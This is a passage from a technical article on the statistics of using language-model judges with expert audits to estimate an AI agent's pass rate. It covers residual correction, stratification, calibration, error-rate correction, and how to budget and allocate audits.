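The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the audited sample and the pool. Suppose the experts pass 72% of the audited transcripts, and the judge passes 78% of them but only 76% of the pool. The audited sample probably has too many good transcripts. A weight of 1 subtracts the full 2 points from the experts' 72% and gives 70.0%, while a weight of 0.79 subtracts 1.6 points and gives 70.4%.

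The best weight follows from the variance of Y − λF, which is what the evaluator now averages over the audits:

Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F).

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F).

Substituting λ* into the formula gives (1 − ρ²) Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and scores. In the example, the covariance is 0.145 and the variance of the scores is 0.182, so λ* is 0.79. The correlation is 0.74, so 45% of Var(Y) remains and the standard error is 1.33 points.

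For a pass/fail judge, λ* is the share of true passes among the transcripts the judge passes minus the share among those it fails. Here the shares are 89.5% and 10.0%, so λ* is 0.79. Full correction treats this difference of 79 percentage points as if it were 100.

Tuning the weight helps little here because the parabola is flat near its lowest point. A weight that differs from λ* by d adds d² Var(F) to the variance, so using 1 instead of 0.79 adds only 8%. Any weight between 0 and 1.59 gives a lower variance than ignoring the judge.

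The gain is much larger for a bad judge. Full correction gave the judge with reversed labels a standard error of 3.60 points, and its best weight, −0.79, lowers that to 1.33. Some versions of the method restrict the weight to between 0 and 1, as *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) does in its description. They would give this judge a weight of zero, which leaves the standard error at 1.99 points, the same as using the verdicts alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ* shrinks to zero as a judge loses its ability to separate passes from fails.

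The best single weight can be zero even when the judge's scores are useful. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct an example where the outcome is X plus noise, X averages 1, and the prediction is (X − 1)² − 1. As X increases, the prediction falls until X reaches 1 and then rises. These trends cancel, so the covariance between prediction and outcome is zero, which makes the best weight zero. Using the predictions only where X exceeds 1 reduces the variance of the estimate by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to verified and unverified cases.

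The running example has a milder version of this problem. The best weight is 0.93 for transcripts the judge labels with high confidence and 0.32 for those it labels with low confidence, so a single weight of 0.79 relies too much on the low-confidence labels and too little on the high-confidence ones. Using a separate weight for each group, with audits in proportion to group size, lowers the standard error to 1.19 points.

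### Fitting the weight with few audits

The evaluator has to estimate λ*, usually from the same audits. As with any model fitted to the audits, this introduces a slight bias unless the evaluator uses cross-fitting. The bias hardly matters with hundreds of audits, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

Noise in the fitted weight is a bigger concern in small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve and the verdicts depend on them linearly, fitting the weight multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 3). Combining that with the reduction to 1 − ρ², a fitted weight beats the plain average of verdicts only if

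ρ² > 1/(n − 2).

With 500 audits, a correlation of 0.05 between the judge's scores and the verdicts is enough for tuning to improve on using the verdicts alone, but with 20 audits the correlation has to exceed 0.24. The guarantee in *PPI++* that tuning never does worse than using the verdicts alone therefore applies only to large samples.

*Regression for the Mean* (2024) found the problem in real data. On datasets about plankton, protein structures and forests, PPI++ failed to beat the plain average at several sample sizes. It also failed on one set of language-model refusals but succeeded on another, where the scores had twice the variance. Low variance may explain the failures, because λ* divides by Var(F) and is unstable when Var(F) is small. If a judge passes 99% of outputs, a random sample of 100 audited outputs includes about one that the judge failed, and the slope depends on the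 expert's verdict on that output.

A *ridge* penalty stabilises the ratio by adding a positive constant α to the denominator:

λ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + α).

The ridge penalty α pulls the weight towards zero, most strongly when the scores barely vary. With α = 0.02, the weight in the running example falls from 0.79 to 0.72, which raises the variance by about 1%. For the judge that passes 99% of outputs, the same penalty cuts the weight by two thirds. The evaluator can choose α by leaving out each audited case in turn and checking how well the others predict it. In *Regression for the Mean*, the ridge version and a version that fits an S-shaped curve matched or beat both PPI++ and the plain average on every research dataset, though the improvement was modest on some.

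### Forming strata instead of correcting

An evaluator who has not yet drawn the audits can avoid fitting a weight. The evaluator sorts the pool by the judge's score, divides it into bands, audits each band in proportion to its size and averages the verdicts within each. The estimate is the average of these band means, weighted by each band's share of the pool. Because the scores are used only to spread the audits across the pool and only verdicts are averaged, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is.

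In the running example, the judge's label and confidence define four strata. Proportional sampling puts 320 audits in the confident passes, 60 in the unsure passes, 40 in the unsure fails and 80 in the confident fails. The standard error is 1.19 points, the same as with a separate weight for each confidence group.

Forming just two strata, from the judge's label alone, gives 1.33 points, the same as the best single weight, because both methods do the same arithmetic. With a pass/fail judge, the fitted λ is the audited pass rate among judge passes minus the rate among judge fails. Substituting this into the tuned estimate gives 0.76 times the first rate plus 0.24 times the second, which is the stratified mean. The methods differ only in that stratification sets the number of audits in each group beforehand, while the tuned estimate adjusts for it afterwards.

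Graded scores behave similarly. The correction is λ times the gap between the mean score in the pool and the mean score in the audits. If each narrow score band makes up the same share of the audits as of the pool, the two have nearly the same mix of scores, so the gap is almost zero. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, ten equal bands leave only 1% of the variance inside the bands.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much correction adds after stratification. They used three collections of human preferences between model responses, and a question-answering dataset in which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 systems. Every output had a human verdict, so they knew the true average. They hid the verdicts, revealed a quarter of them under each sampling plan and measured how far the estimates were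 from that average. Their reference method was the stratified mean with ten score bands, repeated within task or opponent groups where the data had them.

On the preference data, stratification alone cut the mean squared error by 7–38% compared with sampling without score bands, and correction alone cut it by 5–38%. The two gains overlap almost completely. Once the ten bands were in place, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only a further 1.00–5.27% across all the main tests. Liu and colleagues calculated these best corrections from the full set of verdicts, so a real evaluator could not expect to match them. When they randomly reassigned the scores among the outputs, the benefit of stratifying disappeared, which indicates that it came from the information in the scores.

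Fitting a slope adds error that offsets much of the small gain still available. On the question-answering data, each band received about 25 audits. By the rule above, a slope fitted on 25 audits lowers the error only if the scores explain more than 4.3% of the variance left in the band, and the best correction removed between 1.5% and 5.3% of that variance. On the preference data, fitting a separate slope in every band raised the mean squared error by 3–9%. A ridge-penalised slope shared across bands was safer but changed the error very little, with effects ranging from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.5% increase.

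They recommend starting with proportional sampling in score strata and a stratified mean, and adding a correction only if it improves on that. More strata can increase the error. With 100 audits on one of the preference datasets, ten bands in each of four task groups made 40 strata, and 30 of them received only two audits each. Five bands per group gave a smaller error. A correction helps more when the strata are coarse, when the evaluator has several useful predictors that would make too many strata, or when someone has already drawn the audits without using the scores.

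### Calibrating the scores

A tuned weight assumes that the true pass rate rises in a straight line with the score, which is often not the case with real judges. A judge that scores outputs from 0 to 100 might give nearly all of them between 70 and 95, with most of the real differences in quality between 85 and 90. *Calibration* replaces each score with the average verified outcome at that score, as the four pass rates did earlier for the judge's labels. The best weight for a perfectly calibrated score is 1, so it needs no further tuning.

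In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn this conversion from a small verified sample with *isotonic regression*, which fits the closest curve that never falls as the score rises. The procedure sorts the verified cases by score, then merges neighbouring groups of cases whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher average outcome. It stops when no such pair remains. The resulting curve is a staircase, and the height of each step is the average outcome of the verified cases on it.

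Averaging the heights over the pool is therefore close to taking a stratified mean, with strata that depend on the verdicts. Because of this dependence, Landesberg and Narayan add an average residual computed with cross-fitting, as in the AIPW estimator.

The test of the method used 4,961 prompts answered by five configurations of language models. GPT-5 supplied the verified outcomes, and a much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, acted as the judge at about one sixteenth of the cost. Averaged over many sample sizes, calibration cut the typical error from 8.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Including response length in the calibration ranked the five configurations correctly more often but raised the typical error slightly, to 2.6 points. The test shows that cheap scores can reproduce those of a stronger model, but human verdicts may be harder to predict.

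Landesberg and Narayan learn the calibration on one configuration and reuse it for the others. To test whether it still holds, the evaluator verifies 50–200 outputs from each new configuration and checks whether the average residual is zero. In their data, the calibration held for another run of the same model, a larger model and a changed prompt. It failed for a configuration instructed to be unhelpful, which the calibrated judge overrated by 31 points.

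A check of this size can only catch large errors. In the running example, perfectly calibrated scores leave residuals with a standard deviation of 27 points, so 100 audits measure the average residual to within about 5 points. The evaluator would usually miss a bias of 3 points. Always adding the average residual to the estimate, even when that average isn't significantly different from zero, removes the bias but adds sampling error.

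### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Medical researchers face a related problem, because errors in a screening test bias estimates of how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses the test's known error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

The method uses two rates. The *sensitivity*, s, is the share of true passes that the judge passes, and the *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of true fails that it passes. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate p is

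p = θs + (1 − θ)f.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the running example, the judge passes 6,800 of the 7,040 true passes and 800 of the 2,960 true fails, so s is 96.6% and f is 27.0%. The formula gives (76.0 − 27.0)/(96.6 − 27.0), which is 70.4%.

The formula gives the right answer, but it is inefficient when the audits are drawn at random from the same pool. Fiedler shows that in that case it is identical to the tuned estimate with λ = 1/(s − f). In the example, this makes the weight 1.44, far above the best value of 0.79, and raises the standard error to 1.79 points. As the judge gets worse, s − f shrinks, so this weight grows, whereas the best weight falls towards zero.

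Lee and colleagues calculate when the method is more precise than averaging the same number of verdicts. If the judge is equally accurate on passes and fails, it must be right at least 85% of the time, even at a true pass rate of 50%, where the method does best. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval. This suggests that the task matters as much as the judge.

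Landesberg and Narayan compared the error-rate method with calibration on 9,999 preference pairs, using equal numbers of verified labels. The typical error was 0.4 points for calibration and 6.1 for the error-rate method. The error-rate method divides by a small s − f, and it also has to turn a graded score into a pass or a fail, which discards information.

Some of the instability comes from estimating s and f without constraints from a handful of cases. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead fit the two rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping each of the judge's rates within a plausible range. They set that range with a 75% Bayesian interval from the verified cases, so it narrows as labels accumulate. They accept some bias when the range misses the true rate in exchange for lower variance. The method had up to 9%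 lower mean squared error than its unstratified competitors. A version with separate rates for each level of judge confidence had up to 30% lower error than the best alternative, and the improvement was largest when labels were scarce.

### Different pass rates, same error rates

The error-rate method has one real advantage, which is that the verified cases need not have the same pass rate as the outputs under evaluation. Suppose a new version of the agent truly passes 40% of its tasks, and the judge still recognises 96.6% of true passes and wrongly passes 27.0% of true fails. The judge reports 54.9%. An evaluator with no new audits could apply what the old pool taught in several ways:

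| Correction carried over from the old pool | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9% |
| Subtract the old average error of 5.6 points | 49.3% |
| Use the old pass rates among judge passes and judge fails | 53.6% |
| Use the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate | 40.0% |

The old average error is too small because the new version fails more often, which gives the judge more chances to make false passes. The calibrated rates are also wrong, because a judge's pass is weaker evidence of a true pass when failures are more common. Only the last method separates the judge's behaviour from the agent's success rate.

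Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the true pass rate at 50% and varied the rate in the verified cases from 25% to 75%. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method, calibration. It was off by 14 points when passes made up 30% or 70% of the verified cases instead of about half, while the error-rate method was off by less than 0.7 points.

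This makes the method useful for an existing collection of verified cases, such as one with extra failures gathered to study the judge. The evaluator can also choose how many true passes and true fails to include, which makes the estimate more precise. An evaluator who audits a random sample of the pool has no such mismatch to correct.

### When error rates don't carry over

The advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on every model, given the true outcome. Suppose a second model produces only transcripts like the 2,000 unsure ones in the running example. The judge passes 60% of them and the true rate is 44%. Using the error rates from the whole pool gives

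(60.0 − 27.0) / (96.6 − 27.0) = 47.4%.

The estimate is 3.4 points too high. On these transcripts, the judge correctly passes only 77.3% of true passes and wrongly passes 46.4% of true fails.

Ameur and colleagues derive the bias that remains however many verified cases the evaluator collects from other models. If s and f are the rates measured there, and s′ and f′ are the rates on the model under evaluation, the bias is

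B = [ θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f) ] / (s − f).

In the example, the lower sensitivity reduces the estimate by 12.2 points and the higher false-positive rate raises it by 15.6. These errors nearly cancel only because of this model's pass rate. For a model with the same kind of transcripts but a true pass rate of 80%, the estimate would be 63.4%.

The bias can arise even if the judge doesn't favour any particular model. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge treats transcripts with the same features and the same true outcome alike, whichever agent produced them. But if the judge's accuracy depends on a feature such as length, and one agent produces longer transcripts than another, the judge's average error rates still differ between the two agents. A judge that is equally inaccurate on every kind of transcript causes no bias.

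In a simulation with four agents by Ameur and colleagues, carried-over error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 points, compared with less than 0.3 points with random audits of each agent. They had designed the data to contain this kind of difference, so the 24.5 points does not predict the bias in an ordinary evaluation.

Taking a majority vote over several judge calls doesn't reliably reduce the judge's bias. If the calls are independent, voting makes the judge more accurate on transcripts where it is usually right and less accurate where it is usually wrong. This can widen the gap in accuracy between kinds of transcript, and Ameur and colleagues show that the bias can grow or shrink.

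A better remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of transcript, which Lee and colleagues suggest as an extension. In the example, using the rates for unsure transcripts gives exactly 44%. But each kind needs enough verified passes and fails. In Ameur and colleagues' test with 48 kinds of trajectory, after 600 labels, only 21% of the target agent's trajectories belonged to kinds with at least five verified cases of each outcome. After 4,800 labels, the share was 80%.

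Fiedler found, using real model outputs, that correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on another model can make the accuracy estimate much worse. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with the final answers removed. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct the scores for both models. In biology, the judge Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%. The uncorrected judge scores gave an estimate of 69.9%, and the correction lowered it to 24.4%. PPI++ gave 80.7% with the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

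The s − f gap for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, a difference large enough to make an evaluator cautious about reusing error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting both gaps, and an interval for the difference, before doing so. But on the mathematics questions that interval included zero, even though the correction with reused error rates put Gemma's accuracy at 66.8% when it was actually 73.8%. The check also requires verified outcomes from each new model. An evaluator who draws those cases at random can use them directly in a residual correction, which doesn't need the error rates to match.

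## How many outputs to audit

So far the running example has used a fixed 500 audits. An evaluator who knows what precision they need can instead calculate how many audits to run. If the pool of outputs already exists, that is the only number to choose. If the evaluator can collect as many outputs as they like, they also have to choose how many to score, and the same budget pays for both scoring and auditing.

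### Planning with a fixed pool

With n random audits, the variance of the estimate is (1 − n/N)S²/n, where S² is the variance of the verdicts or residuals. Setting this equal to e², the square of the wanted standard error, and solving for n gives

n = S² / (e² + S²/N).

For the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, the formula gives these numbers of audits:

| Use of the judge's scores | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
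|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 1,725 | 4,547 |
| Full correction | 246 | 917 | 2,875 |
| Best single weight | 228 | 853 | 2,716 |
| Four strata, or calibrated scores | 185 | 699 | 2,312 |

Full correction halves the number of audits needed for a standard error of 2 points, but cuts it by only 37% for a standard error of half a point. The saving is smaller because experts must verify a large part of the pool to reach half a point, which leaves fewer unaudited outputs whose scores can improve the estimate.

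If the target is the wider population, having only 10,000 transcripts also limits the precision. With the best single weight, a standard error of 1 point then requires about 1,050 audits instead of 853.

Sometimes the evaluator wants to detect a difference rather than reach a given standard error. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate the number of audits for this case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be at most the difference divided by 2.80. Suppose a company requires a pass rate of 75% and wants to detect an agent that falls 5 points short. It needs a standard error of 1.78 points, which takes about 310 audits from the pool with full correction and 615 without the judge.

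Their rule of thumb is that a judge reduces the number of audits by ρ², the squared correlation between scores and verdicts, when scored outputs greatly outnumber audits. In the running example ρ² is 0.55, so the best single weight saves about 55% of the audits. For a pass/fail judge, the evaluator can calculate ρ² from the true pass rate θ, the judge's pass rate p, its sensitivity s and its false-positive rate f:

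ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / [p(1 − p)].

All of these numbers are guesses before the audits begin, and an optimistic guess leaves the evaluator with too few audits. Someone who expected a ρ² of 0.7 would plan 589 audits for a standard error of 1 point. With the actual 0.55, they would get 1.22 points. Borrowing the number from another task is risky. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. (The measure was weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce.)

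### Choosing how many outputs to score

When the supply of outputs is unlimited, scoring more of them reduces the number of audits, but only down to a floor. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* expresses the wanted precision as n\*, the number of expert verdicts that would achieve it alone. Solving its variance formula for the number of audits gives

n = n\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n\*/N),

where N is now the number of outputs scored. To match 500 verdicts with the running example's judge, the evaluator needs 309 audits after scoring 1,000 transcripts, 260 after scoring 2,000 and 230 after scoring 10,000. No amount of scoring brings the number below 224.

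Scoring more outputs with a weak judge saves almost no audits. If the target is the precision that 100 verdicts alone would give and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the scored outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the audits needed from 95 to 92. With a ρ² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

These formulas give many combinations of scores and audits with the same precision, and prices determine which is cheapest. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve this problem for residual correction. Let c be the price of one judgment and C the price of one audit. Let V be the variance of the verified outcomes and M the mean squared residual. If the judge scores T outputs and the experts audit n of them at random, the variance of the estimate is

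(V − M)/T + M/n,

and the total cost is cT + Cn. One more dollar spent on judging reduces the variance by (V − M)/(cT²), and one more dollar spent on audits reduces it by M/(Cn²). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Rearranging gives the best fraction to audit:

n/T = √[ (c/C) × M/(V − M) ].

The fraction doesn't depend on the budget. A larger budget buys more scores and more audits in the same ratio.

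Suppose a judgment costs $0.05 and an audit costs $10. In the running example, V is 0.2084 and M is 0.1040, so M/(V − M) is very close to 1 and the best fraction to audit is about √(0.05/10), or 7.1%. A budget of $5,000 then covers judge scores for about 6,600 outputs, at a cost of $331, and 467 audits. The standard error is 1.54 points, compared with 2.04 if the whole budget is spent on 500 audits. The target is the population, because the evaluator draws new outputs from it.

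| Fraction audited | Outputs scored | Audits | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33,333 | 333 | 1.78 |
| 5% | 9,091 | 455 | 1.55 |
| 7.1% | 6,615 | 467 | 1.54 |
| 10% | 4,762 | 476 | 1.55 |
| 20% | 2,439 | 488 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 990 | 495 | 1.78 |
| No judge | 0 | 500 | 2.04 |

The exact fraction matters little, because halving or doubling it raises the standard error by less than 2%. This helps because V and M are also guesses at the planning stage.

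At the best fraction, the standard error is [√(c(V − M)) + √(CM)] / √B, where B is the budget. Solving for B gives the cost of a given precision. In the example, a standard error of 1 point costs about $11,900 with the judge and $20,800 with audits alone, so using the judge saves 43%.

A better judge reduces the audit fraction but hardly changes the number of audits. With calibrated scores, M falls to 0.075 and the best fraction to 5.3%. The same $5,000 buys 8,600 scores and 457 audits, with a standard error of 1.34 points. If the judge were free, the whole budget would buy 500 audits, and the best fraction would fall towards zero as the evaluator scored more outputs. With uncalibrated scores, the standard error would then approach 1.44 points, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the price of audits, which limits how many the evaluator can buy.

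The formula also explains why scoring all 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example cost slightly more than it saved. At one cent per judgment and twenty cents per audit, the best fraction to audit is 22%, but 500 audits covered only 5% of the transcripts. With the same $200, the evaluator could score 3,660 transcripts and audit 817 of them. The standard error for the population would be 1.25 points, compared with 1.44 for 1,000 audits alone.

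Angelopoulos and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of outputs and leave finite pools to future work. When the pool is smaller than the ideal T, the variance formula suggests scoring all of it and spending the rest of the budget on audits. With only 2,000 transcripts, judging them all costs $100 and leaves money for 490 audits, which gives a standard error of 1.63 points.

### When to audit everything

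The best fraction to audit is 100% when M is at least V × C/(C + c). At the example's prices, this happens when the mean squared residual is above 99.5% of the outcome variance. The judge that reverses every label (M = 0.896) and the judge that passes every transcript (M = 0.296) both far exceed this limit. Tuning or calibrating the scores first lowers M and may make such a judge useful again.

If the experts audit every output, the judge's scores cancel out of the estimate, so there is no reason to buy them. In fact the judge stops being worth its price before the formula reaches 100%. Comparing the cost at the best fraction with the cost of audits alone shows that a judge saves money only if

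c/C < (√V − √M) / (√V + √M).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.17. With $10 audits, the judge is worth buying at any price below $1.72 per judgment. At exactly $1.72, the formula gives an audit rate of 41%, but the result is no more precise than it would be if all the money were spent on audits.

### When outputs cost money to generate

The cost model of Angelopoulos and colleagues covers only judging and auditing. This suits transcripts that already exist, such as the logs of a deployed agent. In a new evaluation, each run of the agent may also cost money, so the cost of each scored output is the price of a run plus a judgment. That sum replaces c in the formula for the best fraction. Auditing without a judge also becomes more expensive, but by less, because it needs only one run per audit.

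With the same $5,000 budget, the best plans are:

| Cost of one run | Fraction audited | Outputs scored | Audits | Standard error with judge | Standard error without judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 7.1% | 6,615 | 467 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| $0.50 | 23% | 1,730 | 405 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| $5 | 71% | 412 | 292 | 2.47 | 2.50 |

At $5 per run the judge makes almost no difference, and above about $8 it makes the estimate less precise. The judge reduces the number of audits by adding many more outputs, which are expensive at these prices. An evaluator who considers only the judge's price would audit 7% of the outputs, when the best fraction is ten times as high.

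### The most a judge can save

A better formula cannot make up for judge scores that correlate weakly with verified verdicts. With unlimited free scores, tuned residual correction makes each audited output as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) verdicts used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between scores and verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.3, 0.7 gives 2.0, and 0.9 gives 5.3. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), gains became useful at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the judge increased the effective number of labels by about half.

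*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for pass/fail outcomes and scores, no unbiased estimator can do better than this. The result assumes random audits and estimators that use only the scores and verdicts, not the content of the prompts.

Noise in the verdicts lowers the ceiling further. Chaganty and colleagues define the target as the average of many people's judgments of an output, while each audit buys a single judgment. Let γ be the variance between people judging the same output, divided by the variance in true quality between outputs. Each audit is then worth

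(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

judgments without the metric, where ρ is now the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment. Even a perfect metric, with a ρ of 1, can't push this factor above (1 + γ)/γ. The metric can predict how good an output is, but not whether today's reviewer will be unusually harsh. With a ρ² of 0.55, a γ of 0.5 reduces the factor from 2.2 to 1.6.

In the summarisation and question-answering data, γ ranged from 0.36 to 1.23. A perfect metric would have made each human judgment worth about three, and noiseless judgments with the existing metrics would have made each worth about 1.5. In practice, each was worth 1.08 to 1.15. When people instead edited each summary until it was good, and the amount of editing was used as the measure, γ fell to about a third of its value for ratings of overall quality. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15,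 and it measures something slightly different from those ratings.

### Judges no better than the model they evaluate

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns new models that may be more capable than any available judge. Suppose the model passes a share b of its tasks and the judge agrees with the experts on a share A of the outputs. They assume that A is between one half and b, so the judge makes at least as many errors as the model. Then ρ² is at most one half, and the judge can at most double the value of each audit.

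The argument is short if each of the judge's labels, pass and fail, is right at least half the time:

1. Group the outputs by label. If a share x of the labels in a group are wrong, the verified outcomes in that group have a variance of x(1 − x). This is at least x/2, because 1 − x is at least one half.
2. Averaging over the two groups, the labels leave a variance of at least (1 − A)/2 unexplained, which is half the judge's error rate.
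3. The judge's error rate is at least the model's failure rate, 1 − b, so the unexplained variance is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The total variance of the outcomes is b(1 − b). The unexplained share is therefore at least 1/(2b), which is at least one half.

The number of audits needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance that the judge's scores leave unexplained, so each audit combined with those scores is worth at most 2b audits without them, where b is the model's pass rate. This factor is at most 1.5 for a model that passes 75% of its tasks and approaches two only for a model that passes nearly all of them. Dorner and colleagues' full proof also covers judges that are usually wrong when they give one of the two labels.

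The limit doesn't apply to the running example, where the judge is wrong on 10.4% of transcripts and the agent fails 29.6% of its tasks. Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the model. Here ε is 0.35, so the limit is 5.7, well above the actual factor of 2.2. But if a later version of the agent passed 92% of its tasks and the judge still agreed with the experts on 89.6% of transcripts, the factor could not exceed 1.84. An evaluator who reuses last year's audit plan for a better agent may therefore audit too few transcripts.

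The key assumption is that judging is about as hard as doing the task. When checking is much easier, as it is for code that can be tested, a judge can be far more accurate than the model, which can greatly reduce the number of outputs to audit.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two for strong judges except when they evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, it stayed below two for all six models that GPT-4 judged. Replacing the judge's answer with the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer raised the factor, but not above two for stronger models. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor also stayed below two in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

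A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of outputs experts need to audit. Suppose a model passes 90% of its tasks, and a judge passes a random 90% of the outputs. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no overall bias, but its correlation with their verdicts is zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased judge with zero correlation can exist at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

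### Judges that need more labels than they save

Choi and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026 and reached a more negative conclusion. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and eight answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. On each benchmark, every model judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of target and judge. For the same precision, using the judge required fewer human labels than directly auditing random answers in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro.

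The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, for which direct auditing needed 1.45 times as many labels as auditing with the judge. A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether it would reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it required four times as many labels as direct auditing. With the price of the judge included, the six pairs that needed fewer labels saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Choi and colleagues leave out the cost of generating answers because it is the same for every method when the models have already answered the benchmark. The cost differs if an evaluation pays for extra outputs for the judge to score.

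These results are for the error-rate correction, which can be worse than using no judge. Tuned residual correction doesn't have this problem in large samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with random audits and pass/fail scores, tuned residual correction has the lowest variance any standard large-sample method can achieve. The 50 failures on MMLU-Pro therefore don't show that those judges were useless.

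The number of labels needed can vary greatly between correction methods. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge had an accuracy of 70.0%, a sensitivity of 84.4% and a false-positive rate of 40.2%, which imply that about 41% of the judged answers were correct. At these rates, the error-rate correction needs about four times as many labels as direct auditing, while tuned residual correction needs about 20% fewer than direct auditing. In the running example, an audit is worth 1.5 verdicts under Choi and colleagues' method and 2.2 under tuned residual correction.

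The comparison also favours the judge by assuming unlimited judge scores and the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers among the human labels. Reviewers don't know which answers are correct until they check them, so they would have to check extra answers to get that mix, and the comparison doesn't count those extra checks. With ordinary random audits, the 1.5 in the running example falls to 1.2.

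Based on the MMMU-Pro figures, many judges seem to offer only modest savings on hard questions. A judge that reduces the number of labels by 20% saves money only if an audit costs more than about 18 times as much as a judgment. With $10 audits and five-cent judgments, that judge would reduce the total cost by about 14%.

An evaluator may be able to save as much labeling without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the model's self-reported confidence, then audited answers from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with an expected 2.76 for a simple random sample, which would need about 250 labels to match it.

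## Which outputs to audit

In the running example, the judge is wrong on 4% of its confident labels and 36% of its unsure ones, so an evaluator can benefit from auditing unsure transcripts at a higher rate. With the right importance weights, the estimate is unbiased under any rule that gives every transcript some chance of an audit, so the choice of rule affects only the standard error. In the table below, the evaluator draws a fixed number of audits from each confidence group and applies full residual correction within each.

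| How the evaluator divides 500 audits | Confident | Unsure | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 400 | 100 | 1.37 |
| Equally | 250 | 250 | 1.20 |
| Neyman allocation | 289 | 211 | 1.18 |
| In proportion to the judge's errors | 154 | 346 | 1.38 |
| By an overconfident judge's own error estimates | 50 | 450 | 2.28 |

With proportional quotas, the evaluator would need about 655 audits to match the precision that the Neyman quotas achieve with 500. The overconfident rule is worse than ignoring the judge, since verdicts on 500 randomly chosen outputs have a standard error of 1.99 points.

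### The best audit probability

If the evaluator audits each output independently with probability πᵢ, auditing adds variance (1/N²) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)²(1/πᵢ − 1). The evaluator can't know the residual Yᵢ − Fᵢ before auditing output i but may be able to estimate its size roughly. Let uᵢ be the root mean squared residual among outputs that look the same as output i before the audit. For a pass/fail judge, the squared residual is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so u is the square root of the error rate. Here u is 0.2 for transcripts where the judge is confident and 0.6 for those where it is unsure.

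The best probabilities minimise the sum of uᵢ²/πᵢ while adding up to the number of audits, n. Raising πᵢ slightly reduces the sum by uᵢ²/πᵢ² for each unit of probability. If this reduction were larger for one output than for another, moving some probability to the first output would lower the variance. At the optimum it is therefore the same for every output, which makes πᵢ proportional to uᵢ:

πᵢ = n uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ.

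In the example, the values of u add up to 8,000 × 0.2 + 2,000 × 0.6 = 2,800. The best audit probabilities are 3.6% for confident transcripts and 10.7% for unsure ones.

Substituting these probabilities into the variance formula shows that the optimal rule beats a fixed-fraction audit by

Var(u) / n.

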